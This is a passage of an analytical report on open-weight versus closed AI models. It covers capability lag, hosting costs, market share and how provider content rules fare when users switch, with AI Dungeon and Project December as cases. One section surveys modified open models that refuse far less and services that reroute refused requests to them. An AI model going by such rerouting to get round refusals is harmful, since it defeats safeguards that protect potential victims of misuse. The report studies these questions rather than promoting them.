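| 99% | 99.9% |

A customer with tasks like those in the first row would pay a lot for the closed model, while one with tasks like those in the last row would hardly notice the difference, unless mistakes were very expensive. The formula simplifies by giving each model a single ability, when models have strengths and weaknesses, but the raw scores show the same pattern. On three sets of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored between 96% and 99%, and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%. The homework helper of 2020 could run on either model, but a firm that translates old software into new programming languages would have good reason to stay with GPT-5.5.

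Mozilla concludes that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours. This seems too generous, because the underlying measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla puts that length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and its estimate of how far open models lag implies that they reach about seven hours when closed ones reach 12. Few businesses would accept a system that failed half the time, so the limit for reliably substituting an open model must be well under eight hours.

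A short lag also matters little if frontier models are not yet useful. In Raschka's figures, DeepSeek R1 trailed the frontier by 130 days and Kimi K3 by 95, a modest difference. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but the general point seems right. By mid-2026, a model several months behind the frontier could do work that customers were already paying for.

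An open model that is good enough for a task whose requirements don't change will stay good enough, because the customer can keep the weights. But for many tasks, the requirements rise. If a rival's coding assistant improves by moving to a newer closed model, users will expect more from other assistants, and last year's open model may no longer satisfy them. Open models are therefore most secure as substitutes for closed ones in routine work such as sorting, extracting and summarising text, where customers have little use for further improvement.

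### What the largest models need

A customer may be free to download a model but unable to run it. GPT-NeoX-20B's weights take up about 40 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Holding them takes the memory of 18 NVIDIA H100 chips, and handling requests takes more. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 high-end chips, which would cost $1.6 million, excluding servers, at the roughly $25,000 per chip implied by Solaiman and colleagues' estimate for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly larger, at three trillion weights.

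Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Amazon Ergo, for instance, has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion at a time. This greatly reduces computation, but the machines must still hold all the weights, since the next token may use different ones.

Compressing a model reduces the memory it needs and can leave its quality nearly intact. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight, apparently as Z.ai does when serving the model, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores. It used cloud servers with NVIDIA's H200, B200 and B300 chips. A company can rent such machines too, but it needs engineers to run them and enough requests to keep them busy. Otherwise it will probably use a hosting provider.

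Customers who want to run a model on their own machine can choose a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. A customer without a data centre who wants to avoid all outside rules may therefore have to accept a lag of up to a year, rather than the three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models.

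## Price, hosting and habit: how much use moves to open models

In 2025, most customers stayed with closed models even where an open-weight model looked both better and cheaper. In 2026, some large companies began to move to open models, mainly because their bills had grown.

### Running a model or paying a host

A customer who runs a model on its own machines pays for the hardware once, and after that each request costs little more than electricity. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied discussions from 2023 to early 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models this way. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 through the cheapest API. But another estimated that Apple hardware would have to run at full capacity for six years to break even with using OpenAI's models.

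Both could be right. The first calculation gives a saving of $380 but leaves out the hardware. A $2,000 machine would have to process about 42 billion tokens before the savings covered its price. Someone who has a huge number of documents to process and already owns a suitable graphics card might save money, but someone who asks a few dozen questions a day never will.

A busy host also gets far more output from each machine than a person typing one question at a time. The machine has to read the model's weights from memory for each token it generates, but one read can serve many requests at once. Installing the software takes patience too, and one forum member called it "a usability nightmare".

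According to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), some American users download Chinese models and run them themselves, but many pay hosts such as Featherless and OpenRouter, which also keep the users' data in the United States.

A host has no training costs to recover, and it competes with other hosts that sell the same weights. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, counted 27 companies serving models in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, most of them selling open ones. Several companies may also sell the same closed model, but they don't undercut each other. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found five companies selling Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices, while 16 hosts competed to sell DeepSeek-V3.

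Competition between hosts probably explains only part of why open models are cheap. In Nagle and Yue's data, models with more hosts tend to cost less, but the correlation is only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation in log price. Some developers also set low prices themselves, and hosts tend to stay close to those prices, as most hosts of Kimi K3 did.

### Copying OpenAI's interface

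GooseAI, which sold access to GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022, made switching easier by copying the interface of OpenAI's API. An interface specifies which fields hold the prompt, the limit on the answer's length and the generated text. If a host uses the same fields as OpenAI, a customer needs to change little more than the web address, access key and model name in their software. The makers of the homework helper could have tried GPT-NeoX-20B in an afternoon and gone back to GPT-3 just as quickly if pupils complained.

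OpenRouter offers hundreds of open and closed models through one interface, with one bill, and charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit. If several hosts offer the customer's chosen model, OpenRouter favours the cheaper ones by default.

A shared interface removes only part of the switching cost, because the service behind it varies. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured this in the last quarter of 2025 with data from AI Ping, a Chinese service that distributes requests among hosts. For popular models, most hosts' list prices were within 5% of the developer's own. Other things differed much more:

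- **Speed.** Some hosts answered too slowly in fewer than 0.3% of cases, others in nearly 5%.
- **Length.** Hosts of the same model accepted texts of different maximum lengths. A customer who needs to analyse a 300-page contract can't use a host that accepts only 100 pages, however cheap it is.
- **Errors.** Some hosts reported success but returned an empty answer, or put an error message where the answer should be. The customer's software then has to guess whether the request failed.
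- **Format.** Among 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 offered each tested model through OpenAI's interface, but only 3.6 offered it through Anthropic's. A developer whose software uses Anthropic's format therefore has fewer places to go without rewriting it.

Hosts may also compress a model or add filters without changing its name. Li and colleagues did not establish that every host was running the same weights, so a customer who has tested a model at one host should test it again before switching to another.

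Customers can also benefit from this variation by choosing among hosts. For about 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues calculated that doing so cut the cost by 37.8% compared with the developer's official price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised average speed by about 90%. Several of the authors belong to AI Ping's team, which has an interest in showing that such routing is worthwhile. The comparison did not check whether the answers were equally good.

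### Why most customers stayed in 2025

In daily OpenRouter data for May to September 2025, Nagle and Yue found that open models processed 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. Open models should have taken much of the market by then if switching were nearly free and customers cared only about price and benchmark scores. That summer, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, against $1.86 for closed models, or 87% less. These averages weight each model by use, so they compare what customers bought rather than models of equal quality. But Demirer and colleagues compared models with similar benchmark scores and still found open ones about 90% cheaper.

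Customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 orders of magnitude more than the open model Qwen 235B, for example, even though Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens, against $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Qwen also scored higher on a test of graduate-level science (75% to 67%) and on a coding test (52% to 46%).

To see whether this was typical, Nagle and Yue fitted an equation to the models in use in July 2025:

log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (benchmark scores) + c × (open or closed) + error

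The coefficient c measures the difference in use between open and closed models after accounting for price and benchmark scores. It ranged from −1.0 to −2.1 across versions of the equation. Since e^−1.0 is 0.37 and e^−2.1 is 0.12, open models got 63% to 88% less use than comparable closed ones. In versions that let the effect of benchmark scores differ between open and closed models, the estimate remained large but was no longer statistically significant. The equation also cannot show that openness itself puts customers off.

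Nagle and Yue then imagined that every customer of a closed model had switched to an open one that scored higher and cost less, wherever one existed. Average prices would have fallen by about 70%. Scaled up to the whole market, the savings would have been $24.8 billion in 2025.

This figure is likely too high. OpenRouter accounted for about 0.3% to 1% of the market, so the whole estimate is based on a small sample. And "better" here means better on public benchmarks, which tend to overstate the quality of open models. Some customers who seemed to be wasting money may have tried the open model and found it worse for their own work. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't separate hidden differences in quality from switching costs, trust in a brand or distrust of Chinese models.

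They also considered the reverse case, in which open models vanished and their users moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Total spending on OpenRouter would have risen by only 1% to 3.5%, because closed providers also sold cheap small models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite, so many users of open models had a cheap alternative. But this calculation holds closed models' prices fixed, and providers might well have charged more without open rivals.

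### How much price matters

*State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared models and found that those priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At that rate, a model that cost 87% less would get only about 10% to 15% more use. But this is a correlation across models of different quality. Better models usually cost more and attract more customers, which hides whatever effect price has.

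Demirer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by tracking the same model at different hosts as prices changed from day to day. A 10% price cut was associated with a slightly more than 10% increase in use. This is better evidence that customers respond to prices. However, some of the extra use presumably came from other hosts of the same model, and a customer who moves from one DeepSeek host to another has not left a closed provider. Neither number shows how many customers would leave Claude if DeepSeek became cheaper.

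In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) examined substitution between models more directly by following OpenRouter's traffic around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama showed no obvious change. When Google released the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, demand for it rose quickly, and use of the rivals Fradkin examined did not fall at the same time. Customers seem to have used it for new work. Other events could have affected the results, especially with only three releases, but the evidence suggests that growth in the use of cheap open models need not mean that closed providers have lost the same amount of business.

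The price of a token is also a poor guide to the cost of a finished job, because someone has to deal with the failures. Suppose a job takes 10,000 tokens. A closed model costs $2 per million tokens and fails 5% of the time, while an open one costs $0.25 and fails 10% of the time. (The numbers are invented.) If each failure costs F to put right, the average cost of a job is

closed: $0.02 + 0.05 × F

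open: $0.0025 + 0.10 × F

The open model is cheaper only if a failure costs less than 35 cents. A mistagged customer email may well cost less than that. But if a failure means an engineer has to spend ten minutes finding a bug, the closed model is much cheaper overall, even though its tokens cost eight times as much.

Habit also keeps customers with the models they already use. *State of AI* found that about 40% of the customers who took up Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, and of those who took up Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using the model in the fifth month. Customers who started later left much faster. The study attributes this to early customers finding a model that solved a problem no earlier model could, then building their systems around it. Li and colleagues likewise found that older open models kept much of their traffic after better versions came out. A company that switches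 models has to adjust its prompts and tests even if the interface is identical.

Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and that most of the rest gave over 90% of their work to one. They concluded that in 2025 firms used second models mostly for experiments. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each used a wide mix of models. These findings are compatible because an app's traffic combines the choices of many users, each of whom may strongly prefer one model.

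### What changed in 2026

The saving from a cheaper model grows with the number of tokens a customer uses, while much of the switching cost is fixed engineering work. At OpenRouter's average prices for summer 2025, a small app that used a billion tokens a year would have paid $1,860 for closed models and $230 for open ones. The difference would hardly pay for a few days of an engineer's time. AT&T, which was processing 45 billion tokens a day by September 2026, would have paid about $31 million a year at the closed price and $3.8 million at the open one. AT&T's actual prices will differ, but at that scale even a long and expensive migration can pay for itself within months.

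In 2026, AI bills became large enough to matter to many more companies. Token prices kept falling, but the cost of completing a task rose, and sellers moved from flat subscriptions to charging by use, according to a news analysis carried by Euronext. The analysis cites reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. The dating company Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI over the year, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year.

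In September the Financial Times reported that AT&T runs about 40% of its AI work on open models and aims to reach 70% within a year, according to a Korean summary by 이 (2026), *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*. AT&T says that an open model trained further on the company's data can equal or beat a closed one at particular tasks. Tinder has begun moving some requests from non-technical users to open models. Its chief technology officer considers the strongest closed models sufficient for about 90% of the company's tasks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story. If open models reach that level, Tinder will have little reason to pay more for closed ones.

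Tan (2026), in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*, puts open models' share of AT&T's AI use at 20% by May and 40% by early September. Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI* put it at about 25% on 12 August. The share may have risen very fast between mid-August and early September, or the reports may count different things, since a share of "AI use" could refer to tokens, requests or tasks.

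AT&T uses routers, programs that send easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. This cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by as much as 56%, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a similar effort at Uber, which cut its cost per request by 34% and kept total spending flat from March while usage grew. Hosted open models were one of several measures at Uber, so the savings can't all be attributed to them.

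Platforms that sell many models also saw the shift in their traffic. On the gateway run by Vercel, a company whose tools developers use to build and run web apps, open models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Digital Today reported OpenRouter's statement that, among its key clients, use of open models grew four times as fast as use of closed ones between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. Growth rates can make gains from a small base look large. If open models began with a quarter of the tokens and tripled while closed ones grew by half, open models would end with 40% of the total.

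| Source | Platform | Period | Open models' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% on average |
| Demirer and colleagues | OpenRouter | 2025 | Under 30%, falling after August |
| *State of AI* | OpenRouter | Late 2025 | About a third |
| 이 | Vercel | December 2025 | 7% |
| 이 | Vercel | August 2026 | 56% |

In the table, Demirer and colleagues and *State of AI* disagree about which way OpenRouter's open share moved in late 2025. Demirer and colleagues scraped public pages, while *State of AI* used internal records, which may explain some of the difference. Open models' share also varied between platforms. At the end of 2025, they had roughly a third of the tokens on OpenRouter by one count and 7% on Vercel. The share evidently depends so much on a platform's customers that no single platform can represent the market.

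Many executives still saw little of this. In late August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported that open models were far from the norm in large companies, except in some niches, and were more popular in highly regulated industries. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer of the consulting firm PwC, called them a top topic with clients but said, "I don't see it at scale at this point." The software company SmartBear was still testing where open models would save money. Discussion of open models was more widespread than their use. The Financial Times story cites a count by the research firm AlphaSense, in which executives mentioned open models six times as often in August and September 2026 as a year earlier.

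### Tokens, revenue and firms

Likens and Vercel can both be right, because they count different things. In a hypothetical example, ten firms each use 10 million tokens a month on a closed model, at $2 per million. One of them then starts sorting all its old documents with an open model, which takes another 300 million tokens a month at $0.25 per million.

| Measure | Closed models | Open models | Open models' share |
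|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a month | 100 million | 300 million | 75% |
| Revenue a month | $200 | $75 | 27% |
| Firms that use them | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Suppose one of ten firms uses an open model to sort documents that nobody had sorted before, and the other nine use no open models. If the sorting takes enough tokens, open models could account for most of the tokens used while closed providers still earn most of the revenue. The closed providers would have lost no usage in this example, because the sorting is new work.

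Open models' 56% share of use on Vercel would amount to only about 14% of spending there if they cost about an eighth as much as closed models, as they did on OpenRouter in 2025. This fits the Financial Times' observation that a large part of companies' AI spending still goes to the most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Each measure suits a different question. Revenue best shows how much a provider could lose, and so how much leverage customers gain by threatening to leave. Token counts are a better measure of how much text passes through models outside a closed provider's control, although many of those tokens still pass through a host that can apply its own rules. The number of firms using open models shows how widespread the ability to switch has become, because a firm that sends 2% of its work to an open model has already dealt with the contracts, security review and software,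 and can move the next 20% much faster.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual because they chose a service whose purpose is to let them change models, and they can switch by editing one line of code. Fradkin notes that its traffic comes disproportionately from programming tools and from apps in which users chat with invented characters. *State of AI* found that role-play and storytelling made up more than half of the use of open models. OpenRouter's data exclude chatbots that providers run themselves, such as ChatGPT, and companies that buy directly from a provider.

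Nagle and Yue argue that OpenRouter's figures therefore overstate the open share of the wider market, if anything. That is plausible, but the data also miss everyone who runs a model privately, who may include the keenest users of open models. *State of AI* describes OpenRouter's data as representative of the market, yet lists enterprise use and private machines among the gaps in that data. Its authors work for OpenRouter and one of its investors.

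The AT&T case may be the most telling for closed providers, because the company plans to keep paying them while using open models for additional work. It intends to hold its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI flat in the coming years and meet growing demand with open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to The Information's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills*. The closed providers would keep the difficult tasks, where their leverage is greatest. But a company that has installed a router to save money can also use it to avoid a rule it dislikes, at very little extra cost.

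## What happens to content rules when users can leave

In 2021, two small developers came into conflict with OpenAI over its content rules. The open-weight models available at the time were much weaker than GPT-3. Latitude, the maker of the storytelling game AI Dungeon, changed suppliers but kept the prohibition that had caused the conflict. Jason Rohrer, who ran a chatbot service called Project December, refused OpenAI's conditions and lost access to GPT-3.

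### AI Dungeon in spring 2021

In December 2019 Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a game in which a player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. It had more than a million players within two months, according to Utah Business. In summer 2020 OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3, which Latitude offered to players as a premium model called Dragon. Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020) gives the price as $10 a month. OpenAI cited the game in its own marketing (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*).

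OpenAI was then Latitude's only supplier of language models. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later account of what went wrong, Latitude writes that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, and that it took the matter to OpenAI. Simonite's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, instead emphasizes that a new monitoring system found the stories and that OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* attributes the discovery to OpenAI's own moderation.

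The accounts also differ on whether the rule was new. Latitude writes that OpenAI changed its content policy to prohibit such material, while Utah Business reports that the material already violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse where it had no clear policy. That fits Latitude's version a little better, though OpenAI did not mention the game.

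Latitude agreed with the prohibition, but to enforce it, the company had to either build its own filters in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and the fantasy violence that an adventure game can hardly do without. If Latitude did neither, OpenAI could shut it down, and Latitude had no other model to run. It decided to build its own filters.

On 26 April 2021 Latitude switched on a test version of its filter without telling players. Some began to see a message that the AI didn't know what to say. The filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports that the filter also flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player had typed a swear word, and stopped a player who was writing as a mother from hugging her children goodbye before work. Other players posted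 screenshots of stories that the filter should have caught but didn't.

The first version also banned players automatically. Some of these bans were wrong, partly because the game could write forbidden content that the player had not asked for. Latitude had trained its version of GPT-3 further on adventure stories, and players discovered unsafe material among them. Latitude removed that material and trained a new model, but then concluded that OpenAI's base model had learned from unsafe material too.

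Latitude's staff also read private stories that the filter had flagged. If a flag looked correct, they might read the player's other stories too. Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Vice that this happened in very few cases. That same week, a security researcher disclosed a recently fixed flaw that had exposed everything players had typed. The researcher estimated from the data that about a third of the stories were sexually explicit and that players had marked about half as unsuitable for work.

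Latitude writes that it had to review stories by hand to comply with OpenAI's policy. It stopped in August 2021, after players called the practice an invasion of privacy.

### Where the players and Latitude went

The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, had fallen to 2.6 within about three weeks of the April update. Some players cancelled their subscriptions and looked for alternatives. NovelAI, a new company, offered them a storytelling service built on GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's open-weight predecessor to GPT-J. A Utah Business reporter watched NovelAI's Discord server grow from no members to more than 6,000 in a few days, before the product had reached its first round of testing. NovelAI could promise a replacement so quickly partly because it didn't have to train a language model from scratch or ask OpenAI for access.

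Latitude replaced OpenAI with two suppliers. For Griffin, the smaller of the game's two models, Latitude trained GPT-J further on its own material. For Dragon, it bought access to Jurassic-1, a closed model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. AI21 attributed the switch to OpenAI's policy against violence, which it said restricted quests, swords and fights. AI21 was advertising its own product, but Latitude made much the same complaint about OpenAI's filters.

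The better of the two replacements came from AI21, another closed provider, whose rules were looser than OpenAI's, so AI Dungeon is only partly an example of open weights replacing a commercial API. GPT-J gave Latitude a fallback. If AI21 had later made a demand like OpenAI's, Latitude could have kept a weaker version of the game running on GPT-J while it looked for another supplier.

OpenAI's models later returned to the game. At one point Latitude made ChatGPT the default for new subscribers in place of AI21's Dragon, according to Latitude's *Product Updates*. But ChatGPT worked only with the two stricter of the game's three safety settings, so players who wanted the third had to use another model. By February 2024, according to Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates*, Latitude offered its highest-paying members GPT-4 Turbo alongside several open-weight models, including Mixtral from the French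 company Mistral and two variants of Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI's rules, which had once covered the whole game, now applied only to requests sent to OpenAI.

Latitude kept one prohibition that covers everything the game's AI writes, including private stories. The AI may not produce content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. According to Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook*, boundaries now prevent the AI from producing such content, players aren't penalized for running into them, and no human reviews what happened. Latitude still moderates the stories that players publish, which must follow rules on ratings.

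| | Spring 2021 | After Latitude changed suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual exploitation of children | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Violence and sex between adults | Latitude allowed them; OpenAI's own filters did not | Allowed, depending on the model and setting |
| Private stories that trip the filter | Staff might read them | Nobody reads them |
| Penalty in private play | Possible ban | None |

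Latitude kept the prohibition but gave up its means of finding and removing people who try to break it. A player who hits one of the new boundaries can reword the request and try again as often as he likes. Latitude writes that players now rarely have trouble with the filters. This is evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't indicate how much prohibited content gets through.

### Project December

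Rohrer, a game designer, built Project December to let people talk with invented characters. A user wrote a short description and one sample line of speech, and the model replied as that character. The default character was a friendly companion called Samantha. One user, Joshua, recreated his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier. A newspaper article about him brought the service wide attention in 2021.

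OpenAI then took a closer look. In an interview that summer on the podcast DevNews, Rohrer said that OpenAI wanted him to record all conversations and flag some of them. It worried that people would take a character's advice, for instance on whether to kill themselves or whom to vote for. It also objected that users could train characters to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021). Rohrer refused to monitor his users, and at the start of September he announced that OpenAI had sent him Samantha's "death sentence".

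Rohrer's Project December already offered GPT-2 as its cheap option, and he said in the DevNews interview, before the cut-off, that he had also connected GPT-J. Futurism reports that Samantha kept running for a time on "weaker, less convincing" models, which it doesn't name but which were probably GPT-2 and GPT-J. Rohrer then ended Samantha altogether. GPT-J therefore did not successfully replace GPT-3 there, although it did for part of AI Dungeon.

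The service's prices give a rough idea of how much quality its users stood to lose. A character that cost 100 credits, or 50 cents, lasted about 100 replies on GPT-2 but only about 16 on GPT-3. People who chose GPT-3 paid about six times as much per reply for a better conversation, even though the same service offered GPT-2, so an open model that matched GPT-2 would have been a poor substitute for them.

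Latitude accepted OpenAI's prohibition but was hurt by the deadline, the errors and the reading of private stories. Rohrer objected to any monitoring. He called it a gross violation of privacy and told The Register, as quoted by Futurism, that a conversation with a chatbot is the most private kind possible because no other person takes part. In both cases the complaint was largely about surveillance. To enforce even a narrow rule that most people would accept, a provider needs a person or a program to read what everyone types in private conversations.

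### How much a rule prevents

Suppose a provider bans some harmful use of its model and manages to end it on its own servers. Some of the people involved give up, and others take their project to a different model. Let m be the share of the barred use that moves, and q the harm that each unit of it does in the new place, relative to the harm it did before. The harm that remains is m·q, so the rule prevents

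1 − m·q

of the original harm. If 60% of the use moves, and does 70% as much harm there, the rule prevents 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58 of the harm. If the moved use does 20% more harm than before, the rule prevents only 0.28. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Share that moves (m) | Prevented if q = 0.7 | Prevented if q = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
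| 0.9 | 0.37 | −0.08 |

The ban increases total harm whenever q is greater than 1/m, as in the bottom right corner. If m is 0.6, the use that moves would have to become about 1.7 times as harmful for this to happen.

One would expect q to be below 1, because the substitute is usually a weaker model and takes some trouble to set up. It can exceed 1 because the provider may have been preventing some harm even before the ban. A provider that can read requests may notice a fraud in progress, close the account for breaking some other rule, or report the person to the police. On a private machine nobody is watching. Let a be the harm a person does with the substitute, relative to what he would have done with the provider's model if nobody had been watching, and let d be the share of that harm which the provider's monitoring already prevented. Then

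q = a / (1 − d).

If a substitute is 90% as useful for the purpose and its users' previous provider had been stopping a quarter of the harm, q is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2. If the provider had been stopping none of the harm and the substitute is 70% as useful, q is 0.7. The substitute's relative usefulness, a, can also exceed 1, since a model on a private machine has no fee per token and no quota, and its user can choose a version that refuses less.

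A provider that reads its logs carefully loses more by banning users than an inattentive one does, because if they switch to open-weight models it can no longer see what they do. Banning them may still be right, since most of the harm could come from people who won't bother to switch.

The formula assumes that the provider catches everybody. If it catches only a share c, and the rest carry on as before, the rule prevents c × (1 − m·q) of the harm. With c at 0.8, the earlier results of 0.58 and 0.28 fall to about 0.46 and 0.22. The formula also leaves out people who leave for innocent reasons, perhaps because a filter flagged their laptop, and later use the unmonitored model for something harmful. This would add new harm after the ban.

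None of the accounts of AI Dungeon or Project December measures m. NovelAI's 6,000 Discord members are about 0.6% of AI Dungeon's first million players, but this figure is not an estimate of m, because many of the 6,000 may have kept playing AI Dungeon, most had probably never written anything that OpenAI prohibited, and nobody counted the AI Dungeon players who had. Measuring m would require following the same rule-breakers from one service to another. Fradkin watched OpenRouter's traffic around the release of a new model, and the same method could be tried around a change of rules, but it would miss everyone who moved to a private machine, for whom q is likely to be highest.

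### Models that others have modified

Many people share versions of open-weight models that refuse far less than the originals. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a study from the security company 10a Labs, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) tried to count these versions and the software that uses them. The study covered January 2024 to early March 2026.

The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale words and phrases, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 known makers of such models. GPT-5 sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected about 30% as false hits. That left 12,360: 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 blends of several models and 178 harmful datasets. These are counts of pages on the site, so the same weights can appear more than once.

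A similar search of GitHub narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to a modified model. GPT-5 labelled 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious.

The count of 411 malicious applications out of 1,643 is uncertain, because GPT-5 classified each one once, no human checked a sample, and Garcia and colleagues did not measure the error rate. They described the other 75% as "ambiguous", so their results have no category for plainly harmless applications. Their definition of malicious is also broad, covering content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards as well as hacking, fraud and malware. The 1,643 applications include 257 cybersecurity tools and nine programs dedicated to generating malware. Even if all 266 of these were malicious, the remaining 145 of the 411 would be other kinds of application.

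An application on GitHub may also have no users. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (the site's equivalent of bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each. Because the search looked for applications built on modified models, it can't show what share of all open-model use is harmful. Harmful applications could make up a quarter of this small, unusual group and still account for a tiny share of the total.

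Garcia and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before the number of modified models rose sharply, around the time Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on a personal computer, had become easy to use. They conclude that convenience drives use more than supply does. If so, m depends more on how easy a substitute is to install than on whether one exists.

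Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also commissioned a model that refuses very few requests, which it sells through the same service. If a mainstream model refuses a customer's request, the customer can send it to the commissioned model without installing anything. At least 77 applications on GitHub used Venice's service or the commissioned model.

Most modified models are probably much weaker than the best closed ones. The most common size, at 41% of the entries, is three to eight billion weights, which is small enough to fit on a laptop. Modified models also complied with only 74% of unsafe requests in earlier work by Sokhansanj, which Garcia and colleagues cite. Both facts would lower q for a task that needs a capable model, such as writing new malware. They matter much less for abusive fiction or fraudulent emails, which a small model can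 write well enough.

Copying makes takedowns less effective, because deleting an original model leaves its copies in place. On average, others had repackaged each original 2.4 times, under different accounts, in different file formats and sometimes on different sites. After Garcia and colleagues collected their data, an account that had published 936 compressed copies disappeared from the site along with its models. The researchers report that the material persists elsewhere, but they don't count how much.

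The number of copies per model varies widely. One maker's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each, while all the other models averaged fewer than two. Some originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those could still work. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, whereas more than a thousand people made the originals. Removing material from those three accounts would reduce the supply far more than pursuing individual makers, at least until somebody else took over the copying.

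### Whose rules these are

Lee and colleagues read 134 posts and 2,270 comments from the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where users gave their reasons for preferring models without a provider's rules. The forum's members had already chosen open models, and one researcher did the coding, so the study is evidence of what the reasons are but not of how common each one is among users in general.

Members called closed models' filters "paternalistic", and compared a model limited for safety's sake to "a dull knife that can't cut". They wanted to set their own standards for uses such as horror stories and erotic role-play. Others cared more about privacy or stability. One used a model in therapy and could not send patients' information to an outside company. Another's work had broken after an unannounced API update. Several AI Dungeon players had equally serious reasons. The game's rule was meant to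 protect children, but one player told Vice that she had used the game to work through her own childhood sexual abuse, and that the filter and the staff's reading of stories had left people feeling exposed and humiliated.

The forum's members generally saw little risk in misuse, because they thought bad actors would exist whatever models were available. In the formula's terms, they were claiming that m·q is close to 1. That may be true of determined criminals, but it seems unlikely for the much larger number of people who try something harmful on impulse and stop when a program refuses.

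Their other complaint, that private companies decide what everyone may write, is harder to dismiss. A player posting as Wolfe wrote in April 2021 that nearly everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that the company would then widen its enforcement arbitrarily. Latitude later narrowed its enforcement instead, but only after it had other suppliers. OpenAI's rules have changed considerably since. Jan Zoltkowski, who founded the romantic chat service JanitorAI, wrote in The Information that OpenAI sent him a cease-and-desist order in 2023, blocked his site from its API and disabled some of his users' accounts. He wrote that the ban "quietly disappeared" a few months later. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotic conversation for age-verified adults. It dropped the plan in 2026, according to InsideHook's *OpenAI Won’t Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot* (2026), and adults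 who wanted to write erotica had no more say in that decision than in the earlier one.

In OpenAI's defense, a company can reasonably refuse to produce text it finds harmful, and Samantha's text came from OpenAI's computers, although Rohrer spoke of "morality police" controlling what people type into their own. OpenAI also had a practical reason for watching a broad category of content. It reported in 2022 that erotic content was correlated with misuse. A rule covering only the worst material may miss cases that a broader rule would catch, but the broader rule also blocks many people who have done nothing wrong.

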